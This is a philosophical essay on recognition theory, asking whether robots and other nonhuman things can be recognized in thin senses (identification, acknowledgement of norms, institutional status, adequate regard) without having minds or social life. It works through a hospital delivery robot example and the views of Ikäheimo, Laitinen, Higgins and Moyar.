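# Whether Robots and Other Nonhuman Things Can Be Recognized Without Minds or Social Life

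## The senses of "recognition" and which of them a thing can receive

Philosophers use the word "recognition" for a range of attitudes and acts, from telling what an object is to regarding someone as a person. Most of the theory concerns persons and goes back to J. G. Fichte and G. W. F. Hegel, who argued around 1800 that human beings become conscious of their own freedom only in dealing with others who are also free. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recognition*, the idea has attracted lively public and academic interest since the 1990s because it promises to explain what ethnic, religious and sexual minorities want when they are not mainly demanding a larger share of goods. This theory is hard to apply to a robot, which, if it has no mind, can neither want anyone's regard nor return it. Yet people identify robots, make way for them, enter them in registers and sometimes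 thank them.

In *Robots and recognition*, the abstract of a conference talk, the philosopher Heikki Ikäheimo asks whether robots or "artificial agents" could be subjects or objects of recognition. He holds that recognition in one "purely intersubjective" sense is fundamental to sociality and to having a mind, at least in the forms people know and expect. Recognition in this sense, or full recognition for short, means regarding another as a person, in an attitude such as respect, love or gratitude. Ikäheimo's book *Recognition and the Human Life-Form* (2022) distinguishes the purely intersubjective layer of human interaction from its institutional layer.

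He concedes that robots may still be appropriate objects of recognition in other senses of the word, "some less some more trivial", whether or not they have a mind or are capable of social life. The abstract does not list those senses, so the list below is reconstructed mostly from what he and his frequent co-author Arto Laitinen have written elsewhere, and it may include senses he would leave out. "Thin recognition" is an umbrella term for every sense in which a thing can be recognized without having a mind or taking part in social life.

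### The candidates

Ikäheimo and Laitinen (2007), in *Analyzing Recognition*, complained that writers had left their key terms largely undefined and had meant different things by the same word. They therefore distinguished identification, acknowledgement and the recognition of persons. All three have the form "A takes B as X", but they differ in what B and X can be.

Identification is the least demanding sense of recognition. It means taking something to be a particular thing, or a thing of a certain kind, and anything can be identified. In the 2011 volume *Recognition and Social Ontology*, Ikäheimo and Laitinen distinguish numerical identification (as the very entity it is), qualitative identification (as having certain qualities) and generic identification (as belonging to a certain species). None of these involves approval. Laitinen (2011), in *Paul Ricoeur's Surprising Take on Recognition*,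 uses revenge as an example. The avenger has to identify his victim correctly, but being identified doesn't give the victim the kind of recognition that humiliated people miss.

Acknowledgement means accepting a norm, value, reason or claim as valid. Here B has to be something normative, such as a rule, a right or a debt. Nobody can accept a physical object as valid, so in this sense people can acknowledge a norm about a robot but not the robot itself. A footnote in Ikäheimo's *Analysing Social inclusion in Terms of Recognitive Attitudes* explains that acknowledging the value of something means acknowledging a claim about it that arises from its value, such as a claim to proper treatment. This distinction is easy to miss, partly because other philosophers, including Stanley Cavell, speak of acknowledging persons.

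In the remaining sense, B can only be a person, or perhaps a group of persons. Axel Honneth, whose account Ikäheimo and Laitinen regard as the most ambitious available, divides recognition into love, respect and esteem. Love responds to someone as a singular, needy being who can be happy or miserable. Respect responds to her capacity for rational self-determination and to the rights and duties that follow from it. Esteem responds to her particular qualities and achievements. Ikäheimo keeps these three kinds but defines them more tightly, which makes them more useful when the candidate is a machine. For him, to respect someone is to take her judgements seriously as possible reasons in one's own thinking. To esteem someone is to take her as a partner in cooperation, who contributes to one's own good or to the good of people one cares about. To love someone, in a definition he takes from Aristotle,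 is to care about her life and happiness for her own sake.

The word can be divided in other ways. The French philosopher Paul Ricoeur began *The Course of Recognition* (2005) with dictionaries, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy he distinguishes as many as 23 usages. Laitinen traces that number to one of the dictionaries, Littré's, from the nineteenth century. Ricoeur organised his book under only three headings: identifying anything as the thing it is, recognizing oneself as a capable agent, and mutual recognition between people. Laitinen objects that this scheme omits the recognition of values and norms as valid, which is central to the contemporary debates. The omission matters a good deal for robots, because a thing without a self could appear only under Ricoeur's first heading, and there would be no place for the rules and values that concern it.

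Laitinen proposes a longer list that adds taking a claim as true, accepting norms as valid, and perhaps recognizing organisations and institutions. Taking a claim as true resembles acknowledgement in one respect. Someone who recognizes that a robot's battery is flat recognizes a fact about the robot, not the robot itself.

Two further senses come from neighbouring discussions. Legal or institutional recognition gives something a status with rights, duties or powers under a system of norms, as when a state registers a company. Adequate regard means responding appropriately to something's normatively relevant features, which are those that give others a reason to treat it one way rather than another. Laitinen (2010), in *On the Scope of 'Recognition'*, makes adequate regard the basis of a much wider concept of recognition.

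### Objects, recognizers and appropriate attitudes

Ikäheimo's abstract covers both subjects and objects of recognition, and what can recognize is a separate question from what can be recognized. In an article on misrecognition, Laitinen counts human persons and groups as recognizers because they can show regard for anything that has significance, value or normative status. Recognizers in this sense can respond to far more things than can respond to them. A geologist can identify a rock without the rock responding. Software that matches faces to names performs identification at most, and the trade name "face recognition" does not make it a recognizer in this sense.

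Philosophers disagree about whether only recognizers can be recognized. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theorists think so, because they regard recognition as a relation between persons. Some of them require mutuality, meaning that one party's regard for another counts as recognition only if the other recognizes the first as a recognizer. Nobody imposes such a condition on identification or on the acknowledgement of norms, so the dispute is about which things can be recognized in the more demanding senses.

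People can direct almost any attitude at almost anything, but not every attitude is appropriate to its object. Ikäheimo borrows an example from Aristotle: it is reasonable to love good wine but absurd to care about the wine's happiness for its own sake, because nothing is good for wine in the relevant sense. Sailors say that they respect a stormy sea, but Ikäheimo does not count this as a recognitive attitude, since a wary sailor does not take the sea to be a judge of anything. Laitinen's essay *Interpersonal Recognition and Responsiveness to Relevant Differences* (2006) gives the general standard for persons, under which recognition is adequate when it responds adequately to the reasons and requirements of the situation.

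If a nurse reports that she respects a robot, her report is good evidence that she has that attitude but poor evidence that the robot merits it. Ikäheimo's concession is about merit, since he writes of robots as "appropriate" objects of recognition. That is a stronger claim than that people sometimes treat them as such objects.

### One delivery robot

Suppose a hospital uses wheeled cabinets to carry medicines and linen between wards. One of them, unit 4, steers itself, stops for obstacles and shows short messages on a screen, but it feels nothing and has no judgement. The staff can still take every attitude on the list toward it, and each attitude can go wrong in a different way.

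In Laitinen's account, a thing can be identified by a distinguishing mark or, more holistically, by its style. A nurse might identify unit 4, a cabinet on a motorised base, by the number on its side, while a colleague who has known it for years recognises the way it pauses at the lift. The nurse is mistaken if the cabinet is really unit 7. A visitor who takes the cabinet and its base for two separate machines makes a different mistake, because they are one thing. Both are errors of fact, and people can avoid them even if unit 4 has no mind.

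The managers have ruled that staff must give way to any unit on a delivery. A porter sees unit 4 coming and steps aside because he accepts the rule. He can be said to recognize the robot's right of way. On Ikäheimo's analysis, "respecting" someone as a bearer of rights is better described as acknowledging the rights, which involves respect for those whose will the rights embody but not necessarily for the bearer. So the porter respects the managers by acknowledging their rule, but he need not respect the robot.

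His attitude would be mistaken if the managers had withdrawn the rule or had never had authority over the corridor. It could also be mistaken even if the rule were still in force. In the 2011 volume, Laitinen distinguishes accepting that a social norm is in force from acknowledging that it has valid normative significance. A porter rushing a patient to surgery may know that the rule is in force and rightly deny that it gives him a reason to wait.

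Next, the hospital enters unit 4 in its equipment register, with an inspection date and a named member of staff responsible for it, which gives the robot a modest institutional status. Ikäheimo and Laitinen divide institutional recognition into an authority's granting of powers and other people's responses to powers already granted. In their example, the law gives a police officer the power to arrest, and others respond to that power by not resisting. They also note that an institutional role can pass from one holder to another, whereas a person's capacity for self-determination cannot. The robot's status can pass on in the same way, because when unit 4 is scrapped, its replacement can take over the inspection schedule and the right of way.

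The comparison is limited because, in their account, institutional recognition applies to persons, so anyone who extends it to equipment has to defend the extension. A register entry can get details wrong, and it can also fail to confer a status if the clerk had no power to confer it. If he listed unit 4 among the nurses, the entry would most likely have no effect, even if he meant it sincerely.

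Adequate regard depends on how the staff handle the machine. Unit 4 has delicate sensors and a high price, and a patient upstairs is waiting for what is inside it. A nurse who guides it carefully over a door sill responds to those features, while one who drags it overlooks them. Someone who is gentle with unit 4 for fear of hurting it makes the opposite error, responding to a feature it does not have. This error is harder to see because the conduct may look the same as the careful nurse's. The narrow and wide accounts of recognition disagree about whether the careful nurse's conduct counts as recognizing the robot or merely shows good sense about equipment.

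Finally, a member of staff may come to respect unit 4 as someone, which on Ikäheimo's definition would require her to take its judgements as possible reasons in her own thinking. She does take the stairs when the screen displays "lift out of order", but she relies on the screen much as she relies on a thermometer, which is different from respecting a judge. Similarly, Ikäheimo distinguishes esteeming someone as a partner in cooperation from valuing something as a good instrument, and unit 4 is, by supposition, a good instrument. Love would require that something could be good or bad for the machine. Gratitude, in the full sense, presumably requires a benefactor who meant to help. A polite "thank you" at the ward door need not express any of these attitudes, so it need not be a mistake.

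Each personal attitude is mistaken when its object lacks the capacity that the attitude responds to, and these capacities differ. A machine with real judgement but no capacity for happiness would meet Ikäheimo's condition for respect and fail his condition for love, though he thinks only persons rationally receive either. He also holds that encountering others as persons is not primarily a matter of knowing that they are persons. A sociopath, as he describes one, may know this and still be unable to care about them or respect them. Classifying unit 4 as a person and responding to it as one are therefore separate errors, and a nurse who confides in it every night may make only the second.

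### What "moral weight" could mean

Showing that thin recognition is correct does not settle whether it carries moral weight. Suppose a visitor kicks unit 4 while it is on its way to the ward. One possible view is that he has broken a duty he owed to the robot. That would require the robot to have moral standing, meaning that it matters morally for its own sake and so can be wronged. Such a duty would naturally follow if respect or love for unit 4 were appropriate, but under the assumptions made about the robot, neither is.

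On another view, the visitor has broken a duty about the robot that he owed to someone else, either the hospital that owns it or the patient waiting for the medicine. Philosophers call this an indirect duty. The term also covers duties based on how conduct affects the person who acts, so someone who thinks that kicking lifelike machines makes people callous can object to the kick for that reason alone. When the porter acknowledges the corridor rule, he acknowledges an indirect duty about the robot, which he owes to the managers or to the people the rule serves.

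Recognition may also involve no duty, as is usually the case with identification. A nurse who mistakes robot unit 4 for unit 7 while both stand empty in a store room has wronged nobody. If the mistake sends insulin to the wrong ward, she may have failed in a duty to the patients, but that duty arises because they need the insulin, not from any claim the robot has to have its number read correctly.

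Adequate regard is the hardest of the thin senses to classify. The features of unit 4 give the nurse a reason to steer it carefully over the sill, but she could have that reason whether she owes the care to the hospital, the patient upstairs, the machine, or no one.

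## The view that full recognition holds only between minded, social beings

Most theorists of recognition would deny that the nurse recognizes unit 4 when she steers it over the sill, whoever she owes the care to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their view as requiring that a recognizer be able to see the other as free and equal. Recognition then places both parties under obligations, so that each can hold the other to account. Unit 4 is a wheeled cabinet and can't see anyone as free and equal, take on obligations or hold anyone to account. The restriction is much older than robots, and the philosophers behind it were trying to explain how human beings become aware of themselves.

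### Two arguments from self-consciousness

Fichte asked how a person finds out that she is free. A locked door shows her only what she cannot do. When another person calls on her to do something, which Fichte named a "summons", she can comply or refuse, and she understands the call only if she takes it to come from someone who freely meant it. Once she understands the other's words as the expression of a free will, she can understand her own words and actions in the same way. She must then grant the other the same sphere of freedom that she claims, provided the other reciprocates. If a robot's screen reads "please step aside", a porter who knows it is a robot can take the message as a summons only by attributing it to the people who wrote it.

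Hegel, who knew Fichte's work, argued from conflict. In the reading that *A Vital Human Need* (Ikäheimo 2009) gives, he begins with a creature that sees everything, including other creatures, as something to want or avoid. When two of them meet, each tries to prove that its freedom matters more to it than any desire, even the desire to live, and so they fight. If one dies, nobody is left to give the survivor the recognition he fought for. If one surrenders and becomes a slave, the master gets recognition only from someone he does not accept as a competent judge. Hegel concludes that each can be conscious of himself as free only if both recognize each other, which requires institutions that secure the rights of both.

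These arguments are about what a self-conscious being needs. Even if they succeed, they don't show that only self-conscious beings can receive recognition, just as people's need for food doesn't show that only people can eat. The master's disappointment supplies the missing step because it concerns what makes someone's regard worth having.

### Praise from a competent judge

The requirement of mutuality, that the recognized party must also see the other as a recognizer, generalises from the master's case. Everyday experience of praise seems to support it. A pianist learns something about her playing when a jury she admires approves of it, but not when the concert hall plays recorded applause after every piece. The jury's approval matters because she takes its members to be judges, and she must do this herself.

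Unit 4 fails the requirement as a recipient of praise. A nurse who compliments the robot may be an excellent judge of deliveries, but the robot does not regard her as one, and it has no view of itself for her to confirm or correct.

However, the pianist's case does not fully support the requirement. It shows that regard from someone who is no judge does little for the person who receives it, but such regard may still be recognition. A scholar may respect a rival who thinks she is a fool. The rival does not accept her as a judge of anything, yet it would be odd to say that her attitude becomes respect only when he changes his mind. Similarly, the master in Hegel's story lacks adequate recognition, but he may still receive some. Laitinen's wider concept of recognition does not require mutuality at all.

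The scholar's case doesn't rule out a weaker condition, that the recognized party must be able to recognize others, whether or not he does so on this occasion. The rival meets this condition, but unit 4 doesn't. The view that full recognition holds only between minded, social beings needs no more than this condition, and Ikäheimo's theory gives a reason for it.

### Ikäheimo's theory of 2022

Writers on recognition have started from actions, relations or attitudes. In *Heikki Ikäheimo, Recognition and the Human Life-Form*, a review of the book of that name, Moyar (2024) reports that Ikäheimo treats attitudes as basic because he thinks an act counts as recognition only if it expresses a recognitive attitude. A hotel clerk who greets every guest with the same warm formula does the right thing, but whether he recognizes them depends on how he regards them. Ikäheimo also distinguishes single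 attitudes from the relationships in which they occur. In *Axel Honneth*, a chapter of the same book, Ikäheimo (2022) treats the admiration friends usually have for each other's wit or courage as part of their friendship but not of the attitude of love, which does not depend on the other's qualities.

Ikäheimo then separates purely intersubjective recognition from norm-mediated recognition, in which people recognize someone as the bearer of rights, duties or powers that existing norms give him. A shop assistant who honours a customer's right to a refund recognizes the customer in this way, and may still despise him. Purely intersubjective recognition is a direct attitude of one agent towards another. Ikäheimo thinks it is more fundamental, because norms get their authority from people who take each other to have a say in them. He writes "respect*", with an asterisk, for honouring someone's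 rights, to distinguish it from respect for her as an authority on what the rights should be, and either can occur without the other.

The theory centres on three dimensions of purely intersubjective recognition. Ikäheimo (2022), in *Spirit*, derives them from three ordinary facts about how persons live. Norms organise their lives more than instincts do. They care about their future and about how their lives go as a whole. They depend on cooperation, directly or indirectly, for everything that sets them apart from simpler animals.

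On the first dimension, recognizing someone means taking her to have authority over norms. A person who follows a norm sees it as backed by the authority of other people who she believes have a say in it, some of whom may be dead or imaginary. Someone who is subject to a norm but has no say in it lacks autonomy in that part of her life. On the second dimension, recognizing someone means caring about her well-being, so that her concerns count when a group decides what to aim at. On the third, it means appreciating her as a contributor to what the group does.

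Each kind of recognition can be conditional or unconditional. It is conditional when it rests on fear or on a calculation of usefulness. Hegel's slave accepts the master's authority because he fears him, and the master may let a clever slave decide how to do a job because the job then gets done better. Ikäheimo uses "respect" to mean granting someone authority without such reasons. Business partners may care about each other's well-being only as far as the business requires, while family members are more likely to care about it for its own sake, and this unconditional concern is love. In the third kind of recognition, valuing someone as useful is the conditional mode and being grateful to her is the unconditional one. Ikäheimo's example is the migrant workers on temporary visas who keep Australian farms running. Farmers hire them because they recognize their contribution, but nobody is likely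 to thank them in a speech.

To be owed gratitude, a person must also have helped freely and for the other's sake. Someone who works for a wage, by contrast, wants her employer to value her work as a means to the employer's ends, because that gives the employer a motive to pay. Ikäheimo sees nothing wrong with this in its place, but he regards only the unconditional modes of recognition as properly moral. In his view, someone acquires the full standing of a person in the eyes of others only through those modes. That standing is one layer of what he calls full-fledged personhood, and the psychological capacities that go with it are another.

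The conditional modes look uncomfortably like the way people treat equipment. The ward staff let unit 4 choose its route because it chooses well, look after its battery because they need the deliveries, and value what it contributes. In 2009 Ikäheimo excluded at least the last of these attitudes, arguing that valuing something as useful is not interpersonal recognition because people can value almost any mere thing that way. But in his 2022 account, the master's appreciation of a useful slave does count as recognition, though of the conditional sort. This raises the question of why the same appreciation would not count when its object is a cabinet.

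The best answer is probably that the master, however callous, relies on the slave's understanding. He gives orders that the slave has to interpret, and he makes threats because he knows the slave could refuse. The staff, by contrast, rely on unit 4 as they rely on the lift. This is plausible, but the difference then lies in what the master assumes about the slave, since his appreciation of results could be the same in either case. A clear line between persons and things is easier to find in respect, love and gratitude.

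### Why the three attitudes do not fit a mindless thing

In the abstract of his talk on robots, Ikäheimo does not explicitly explain why they fall outside full recognition, but one can reconstruct an argument from his definitions. It starts from his view, as Moyar reports it, that unconditional recognition responds to the psychological side of the other's personhood. The argument therefore has to show that a thing without a mind has none of the capacities that would make respect, love or gratitude fitting.

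To respect someone is to respond to their capacity to live under norms and to share authority over them. For Ikäheimo, living under a norm means accepting others' authority over it, and sharing authority involves being able to accept or reject what they demand. A thermostat keeps a room at twenty degrees without holding that the room ought to be that warm. If the room gets too hot, the thermostat has malfunctioned rather than disagreed with the setting. Unit 4 is far more complicated, but by supposition it too conforms or fails to conform to rules that people made, without any view about whether those rules are good.

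Love, as a form of recognition, means taking the other as a "centre of concern", someone from whose perspective things matter. This requires more than having a good of one's own. Ikäheimo holds that any living organism has conditions under which it flourishes or dies, and that these already amount to a simple kind of good and bad. Animals also feel some things as pleasant and others as unpleasant. A fern therefore has a good of its own even though it has no mind, but it cannot be recognized in this way because it has no concern about how it fares. Unit 4 is not alive, so it does not even have a good of its own. A flat battery is bad for the patients waiting upstairs, but not for Unit 4.

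Love, as Ikäheimo understands it, can be unconditional and still require its object to have a well-being that one can care about. It is unconditional in that it disregards qualities like charm and talent, which one person has and another lacks. But if its object had no well-being, a lover would have nothing to be concerned for.

Gratitude is a response to someone's motive. Suppose the lift has failed, and a nurse runs up six floors with a drug because she cares what happens to the patient. The next day, with the lift working, a delivery robot brings the same drug just as quickly. The patient benefits equally from both deliveries, but only the nurse acted for his sake. He may be glad of the robot, and he may be grateful to the people who built or sent it, insofar as they were thinking of patients and not just of their pay, but the robot itself had no motive for him to be grateful for.

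If these steps hold, none of the three attitudes fits a mindless thing, and the weaker condition on mutuality also follows. A being that lives under norms already recognizes others as authorities. On Ikäheimo's account, a being that cares about its future has also come to care about some others. A being that freely helps others for their own sake is concerned for them. So any fitting object of full recognition is itself a recognizer, though it need not return the particular attitude it receives. The scholar's respect for her rival is therefore fitting even though he scorns her, whereas a nurse's respect for unit 4 would not be.

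A critic would do best to attack the premise about fit, by arguing that an attitude towards a thing may be appropriate for some other reason, such as the thing's beauty or its place in people's lives. That may well be true of some attitudes. But to respect something is to take it to have a say, and it is harder to see how that could be appropriate when the thing has nothing to say. Laitinen agrees on this point, although his concept of recognition is wider. In the abstract of a talk on social robots, he allows that people have to treat robots as if they had aims in order to interact with them, but he calls a fully "personifying" stance a category mistake. He also thinks that dividing everything into full persons and mere things is too coarse.

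### How recognition helps to make a mind

Ikäheimo thinks that recognition helps to produce minds as well as responding to them, partly through language. Words have meanings because speakers share norms for using them, and such norms exist only where people treat one another as having authority over those norms. Since thinking about anything complicated depends on language, it depends on recognition too.

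Another argument starts from desire. A creature that could satisfy every want at once would have no reason to look beyond the present. In Hegel's account, it starts to look further when another subject with wants of its own stands in its way. Having to wait makes it concerned about its future. Because its satisfaction now depends on the other, it also has to take the other's concerns into account. Ikäheimo finds the same pattern in developmental psychology and psychoanalysis, in the infant who discovers that the mother is a separate person. Social life depends on these changes, since people work together only if each can see some good in the common aim, and they can agree on an aim only if they have some grasp of what the others care about.

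Not everyone in the field accepts this claim. Joe Higgins, a philosopher who defends the standard reading of Hegel, mentions in *Inside the Canny Valley* (2021) that others, including Dan Zahavi, think there is a basic self-consciousness that does not come from dealings with others. If they are right, recognition helps to form the minds of persons but not minds in general. A machine that had experiences but had never taken part in social life would then have a mind, though it still might not be a fitting object of respect. Ikäheimo's phrase about having a mind "in the sense that we know and expect it" leaves room for such a case.

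The view also faces a puzzle about which comes first, since recognition is supposed both to respond to persons and to make them persons. Moyar gives Ikäheimo's solution, that recognition responds to a potential for full personhood and helps to realize it. It follows that treating a thing as a person does not by itself make it one. The nurse could confide in unit 4 for years without bringing the cabinet any closer to having a view of its own. A machine that learned what others expected of it and came to make demands in return would be a harder case. On this theory, the answer would depend on what the machine could in fact do.

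On this view, what a robot is made of does not settle whether it can be fully recognized. Ikäheimo says that the features that make human beings persons would make members of any species persons, and that human evolution might have turned out differently. The introduction to his book adds that the theory is not "speciesist", because he assumes no necessary connection between being human and being a person. Neither passage mentions machines, so applying them to robots is an inference. It seems a fair one, since he defines personhood by norms, concern and cooperation, without reference to biological material.

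A future machine could meet Ikäheimo's definitions as they stand, though to be a full-fledged person it would also need other people to recognize it. A defender of a stricter view could object that a machine with no life to sustain might have no real concerns, since Ikäheimo insists that the concerns of persons are bound up with the needs of biological life, which no community can abolish by changing its rules. But the dependence of human concerns on human biology doesn't show that only living things can care how they fare, and the objection would need a further argument for that.

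### An obstacle for machines that pass as human

Higgins thinks it would not get this recognition. He argues that recognition presents a "near-insurmountable" challenge to "strong AI", by which he means AI that is human-like in every respect. His argument differs from Hubert Dreyfus's well-known criticism that AI researchers modelled the mind as an isolated processor and left out the body, the situation and society. Higgins supposes that engineers have fixed these problems. The machines he imagines look, think and behave exactly like human beings, and may even be physical copies of the human body.

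Higgins's argument relies on Heidegger and Sartre. He takes from Heidegger the idea that whatever people do ultimately refers to a social role. For example, someone uses a laptop in an office to write a paper for the sake of being an academic, and other people's expectations determine what being an academic involves. He takes from Sartre the idea that each person's choices add to the range of things a human being can do, while the range already established limits what each person can aim at. People maintain these shared norms by recognizing one another, mostly without thinking about it. But a person who knows that her companion is artificial does think about it, and she may dismiss its failures, achievements or odd opinions as products of its manufacture, where she would have accepted them in a human being as ordinary variation. Higgins concludes that the machine would remain outside the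 group of people who recognize one another, however well it imitated them.

This argument goes beyond the failings of present machines, because it applies even to machines with no shortcomings. But since it doesn't depend on shortcomings, it can't show that any machine, present or future, lacks what full recognition requires. It predicts how people will react when they know they are dealing with a machine, so it doesn't apply when they don't know. Higgins himself compares the reaction to racism, sexism and xenophobia. That comparison is a reason not to treat the reaction as a limit on what machines merit, since a xenophobe's refusal to recognize foreigners is no evidence that foreigners are unfit for recognition.

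The prediction is not very firm either. Higgins writes in his conclusion that AI is excluded "by definition", but in the next sentence he says that the bias against artificiality will very likely subside eventually. An exclusion that holds by definition could not fade as people got used to AI. His argument supports the milder claim that people may be slow to accept artificial companions.

He could reply that if being human means belonging to the circle of those who recognize one another, anyone outside it is not human, whatever they are like. Higgins comes close to this when he suggests that someone who could naturally run a hundred metres in five seconds would be at the edge of humanity, if people counted him as human at all. This is hard to believe, because few people would stop listening to the runner or caring whether he was hurt.

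Even if the reply worked, it would show only that the machine was not human, and on Ikäheimo's theory it could still be a person. Such a machine would have a person's psychological capacities without the standing that others confer, which is the position of a slave. Ikäheimo calls the slave's condition "unfree, loveless and thankless", and he counts each of these as a harm whether or not it also damages the slave psychologically. The machines Higgins describes would then have grounds for complaint. Unit 4 is also unfree, unloved and mostly unthanked, but it has no capacities that anyone is failing to recognize.

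### Machines that act but may have no attitudes

So far the case against unit 4 has rested on attitudes, both those that people direct at it and the motives and judgements it lacks. Moyar doubts that attitudes alone can support this case. He agrees with Ikäheimo that an action is not a proper act of recognition without the proper attitude, but he doesn't think it follows that attitudes are building blocks that can be described apart from actions. In his view, we can say what an inner attitude is only in connection with the actions that express it. A manager might claim to respect his staff's judgement but never let it affect a decision. Ikäheimo can say that the manager may have the attitude but fail to show it, whereas for Moyar it becomes unclear what the manager's respect consists in.

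Moyar also objects to Ikäheimo's account of how the attitudes arise. Because nobody can love a neighbour by deciding to, Ikäheimo holds that people can only make themselves more likely to develop the attitude. He describes a recognizer as someone whom the other person affects or "moves". On his account, the attitude must therefore be both caused by the other's presence and a fitting response to the other's personhood. Moyar thinks Ikäheimo should not bring in causation at all, and would rather have people cultivate capacities for action.

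A robot can easily cause a response that isn't fitting. A designer might give unit 4 large eyes and a hesitant voice, and a nurse might be moved by it as she would be by a shy colleague. Ikäheimo can say that her response has a cause but no justification. But he can't treat the strength of her feeling as a sign that she has recognized someone. This is a good reason to distinguish what causes a response from what makes it fitting, even if Moyar is wrong about the rest.

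It is harder to say what Moyar's objection would change for a machine that might itself be a recognizer. A care robot might stop when a patient refuses its help, remember her wishes and argue her case to the staff. If attitudes are the basic unit of recognition, this behaviour is at best evidence of an attitude, and the robot may still recognize nobody. But if attitudes can be described only through the actions that express them, a sceptic who says the robot lacks some inner ingredient has to explain either what it would do differently if it had the attitude, or why what it does is not action.

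Moyar's account makes scepticism about capable machines harder to defend, though it doesn't count them as recognizers. He holds that a proper action requires the proper attitude, so a robot with no attitudes that stopped when a patient refused would not be acting in his sense, even though its movements would resemble deference. Whether a robot that behaves this way has attitudes remains open, and its conduct would count for more in settling that question than Ikäheimo's starting point suggests.

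Moyar's view of norm-mediated recognition leaves less room for machines than Ikäheimo's. Ikäheimo holds that this kind of recognition consists mainly of actions and omissions, and that the parties' attitudes make little difference to it. If so, a ticket gate might be said to recognize a passenger's right to travel when it opens for her valid pass, as an inspector would let her through. Moyar requires inner attitude and outward action to be united. By that standard, an inspector recognizes the passenger's right when he lets her through because she is entitled to pass, but the gate does not recognize it because it has no such attitude.

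## The view that recognition is an adequate response to whatever matters in a thing

A passenger who kicks a ticket gate treats it badly, whether or not the gate can recognize anyone. Laitinen's wider concept of recognition covers how people treat things like gates, although he developed it by thinking about persons.

### What the violinist misses

*On the Scope of 'Recognition'* starts from two insights about recognition. One is the mutuality requirement. The other, which Laitinen calls the adequate-regard insight, is that people want others not only to classify them as recognizers but also to treat them adequately in light of all their normatively relevant features. Suppose an orchestra consults one of its violinists on every decision, and her colleagues regard her as an equal judge of whatever concerns them. But they schedule rehearsals for the mornings when she has dialysis, and in ten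 years none of them has mentioned her playing. Although they recognize her as a recognizer, she still has grounds to complain about how they treat her.

Both insights rest on a third idea, that recognition from others matters because it affects how people relate to themselves. Drawing on Honneth, Laitinen argues in *Recognition, Needs and Wrongness* that someone whom others humiliate or ignore may come to see herself as inferior, or as being in no position to make demands. She then finds it harder to act on her own judgement, even if nobody is stopping her. Like the pianist's need for a competent jury, this supports the mutuality requirement. It also supports the adequate-regard insight, because the violinist's talent and her illness both affect how she sees herself, and her colleagues can help or hinder her with either.

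The insights conflict over how much the word "recognition" should cover. Laitinen divides the dispute into four questions: who can receive recognition, whether it must be returned, what kinds of response count, and what features they must respond to. The mutuality requirement suggests narrow answers. It limits recognition to recognizers who return it, and one might add that the response must take the other as a recognizer or a person and concern features that only such beings have. The adequate-regard insight suggests wide answers, since people can also adequately treat beings that are not recognizers or persons, they can do so without any return, and any response may count if a normatively relevant feature calls for it.

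Laitinen sides with the wide view on responses and features. He considers taking someone as a person an important subclass of recognition, but thinks a definition should not rule out the other cases in advance. He tries to keep both insights on recipients and mutuality.

The adequate-regard insight is about what persons want, and a painting wants nothing, so the insight alone doesn't show that anyone can recognize a painting. Laitinen must also assume that what the violinist is missing is one case of a more general fit between a response and a feature, and that this fit can occur where nobody wants it. This assumption is plausible, since people do speak of giving a painting the attention it deserves. But a defender of the narrow view can accept that such a fit exists and deny that it is recognition.

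### Being recognized and getting recognition

To keep both insights, Laitinen distinguishes recognizing and being recognized from successfully giving and getting recognition. Suppose a woman in a block of flats learns that the man below her works nights, so she waits until the afternoon to practise the drums. On the wide account, she recognizes him, because she responds adequately to his need for sleep. But if he never finds out, he does not get recognition from her, because what she did cannot affect how he sees himself. If he later hears about it, and takes her to be someone whose consideration is worth having, he does get recognition from her.

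Recognition in this sense, like a present, succeeds only if someone accepts it. It can also fail because of the giver. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social and Political Recognition*, a king gets no meaningful recognition from subjects who bow only because he threatens to punish them.

In *Towards (Unilateral) Recognition of “the Technological Other”* (2024), the philosopher Natalia Juchniewicz applies adequate regard to machines. She thinks that a thing can get recognition even if it cannot notice how people regard it. Citing Laitinen's chapter, she writes that technology can "get recognition" as something that people can destroy and that resists their violence. This is hard to reconcile with Laitinen's terms. The abstract of his chapter does not say what makes giving and getting successful, but it does say that the two-part account preserves the full force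 of the mutuality requirement. If a machine could get recognition merely because someone regarded it adequately, getting recognition would be the same as being recognized, and the mutuality requirement would add nothing. He more likely means that people can recognize unit 4 but that it cannot get recognition, so nobody can successfully give it any. Juchniewicz could accept this without losing much, since her argument needs only one-sided recognition.

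The distinction does not lower the standard for how people should treat things. In *On the Ambivalence of Recognition*, Laitinen holds that adequacy is largely the same for one-sided attitudes as for mutual ones. Relationships can add to what adequacy requires, because friends have special obligations to each other and promises create new ones. If the drummer has promised her neighbour quiet mornings, she owes him more than if she only knows about his job. Nobody can make a promise to unit 4 or be its friend in this sense, so how to treat it depends on its features and on whatever people have promised one another about it.

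### What the wide account admits

Anything with a normatively relevant feature can be given adequate regard. Kortetmäki's *Recognition of nature* reports that Laitinen's account covers institutions, artworks and areas of wilderness, and Juchniewicz reports that it also covers states and animals. What counts as adequate depends on the features. A court has authority and depends on evidence, so adequate regard for it includes obeying its rulings and not lying to it. A horse can suffer, and Laitinen thinks the vulnerability of any sentient being calls for concern.

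It is harder to say which feature of a wilderness matters. Kortetmäki discusses the political theorist David Schlosberg's proposal to base respect for nature on its integrity, meaning roughly its capacity to develop and regulate itself. On this proposal, a company that drains a marsh fails to recognize it even if no animal suffers. Kortetmäki finds it unclear whether Schlosberg means adequate regard in general or something closer to the respect that people owe each other as a matter of justice. The two differ because draining the marsh could be a poor response to a valuable thing without being an injustice to the marsh.

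Honneth's view of nature is more restrictive. As Kortetmäki presents it, people recognize nature only indirectly, by recognizing other people's attitudes towards it. A walker who keeps off a sacred hill for the sake of those who worship there is recognizing the worshippers. On Laitinen's account, a walker who keeps off because her boots would destroy the moss can be recognizing the hill itself, whether or not anyone worships there.

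This assumes that the hill has its value before anyone responds to it. In *Primary Recognition and Secondary Recognition*, Ikäheimo attributes a similar assumption to Honneth and contrasts it with the view that recognition helps create the norms and values people live by.

### A painting and a delivery robot

In *Recognition, Needs and Wrongness*, Laitinen argues that people have categorical reasons, whatever their tastes, to protect valuable objects and not to destroy them. When people think about such objects, they also have reason to think of them in ways consistent with their value. Reasons to engage with the objects are optional, so someone who doesn't care for books needn't read any, but she still has a reason not to destroy a library.

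A museum that owns a still life has to keep it out of the damp, and visitors must not scratch it. A visitor who walks past it does nothing wrong. If she stops, the painting calls for a certain kind of attention, and if she only works out what it would sell for at auction, she misses most of what is there. A restorer who brightens the colours to suit modern taste may be devoted to the painting and still respond to it badly, because he overlooks the painter's choices.

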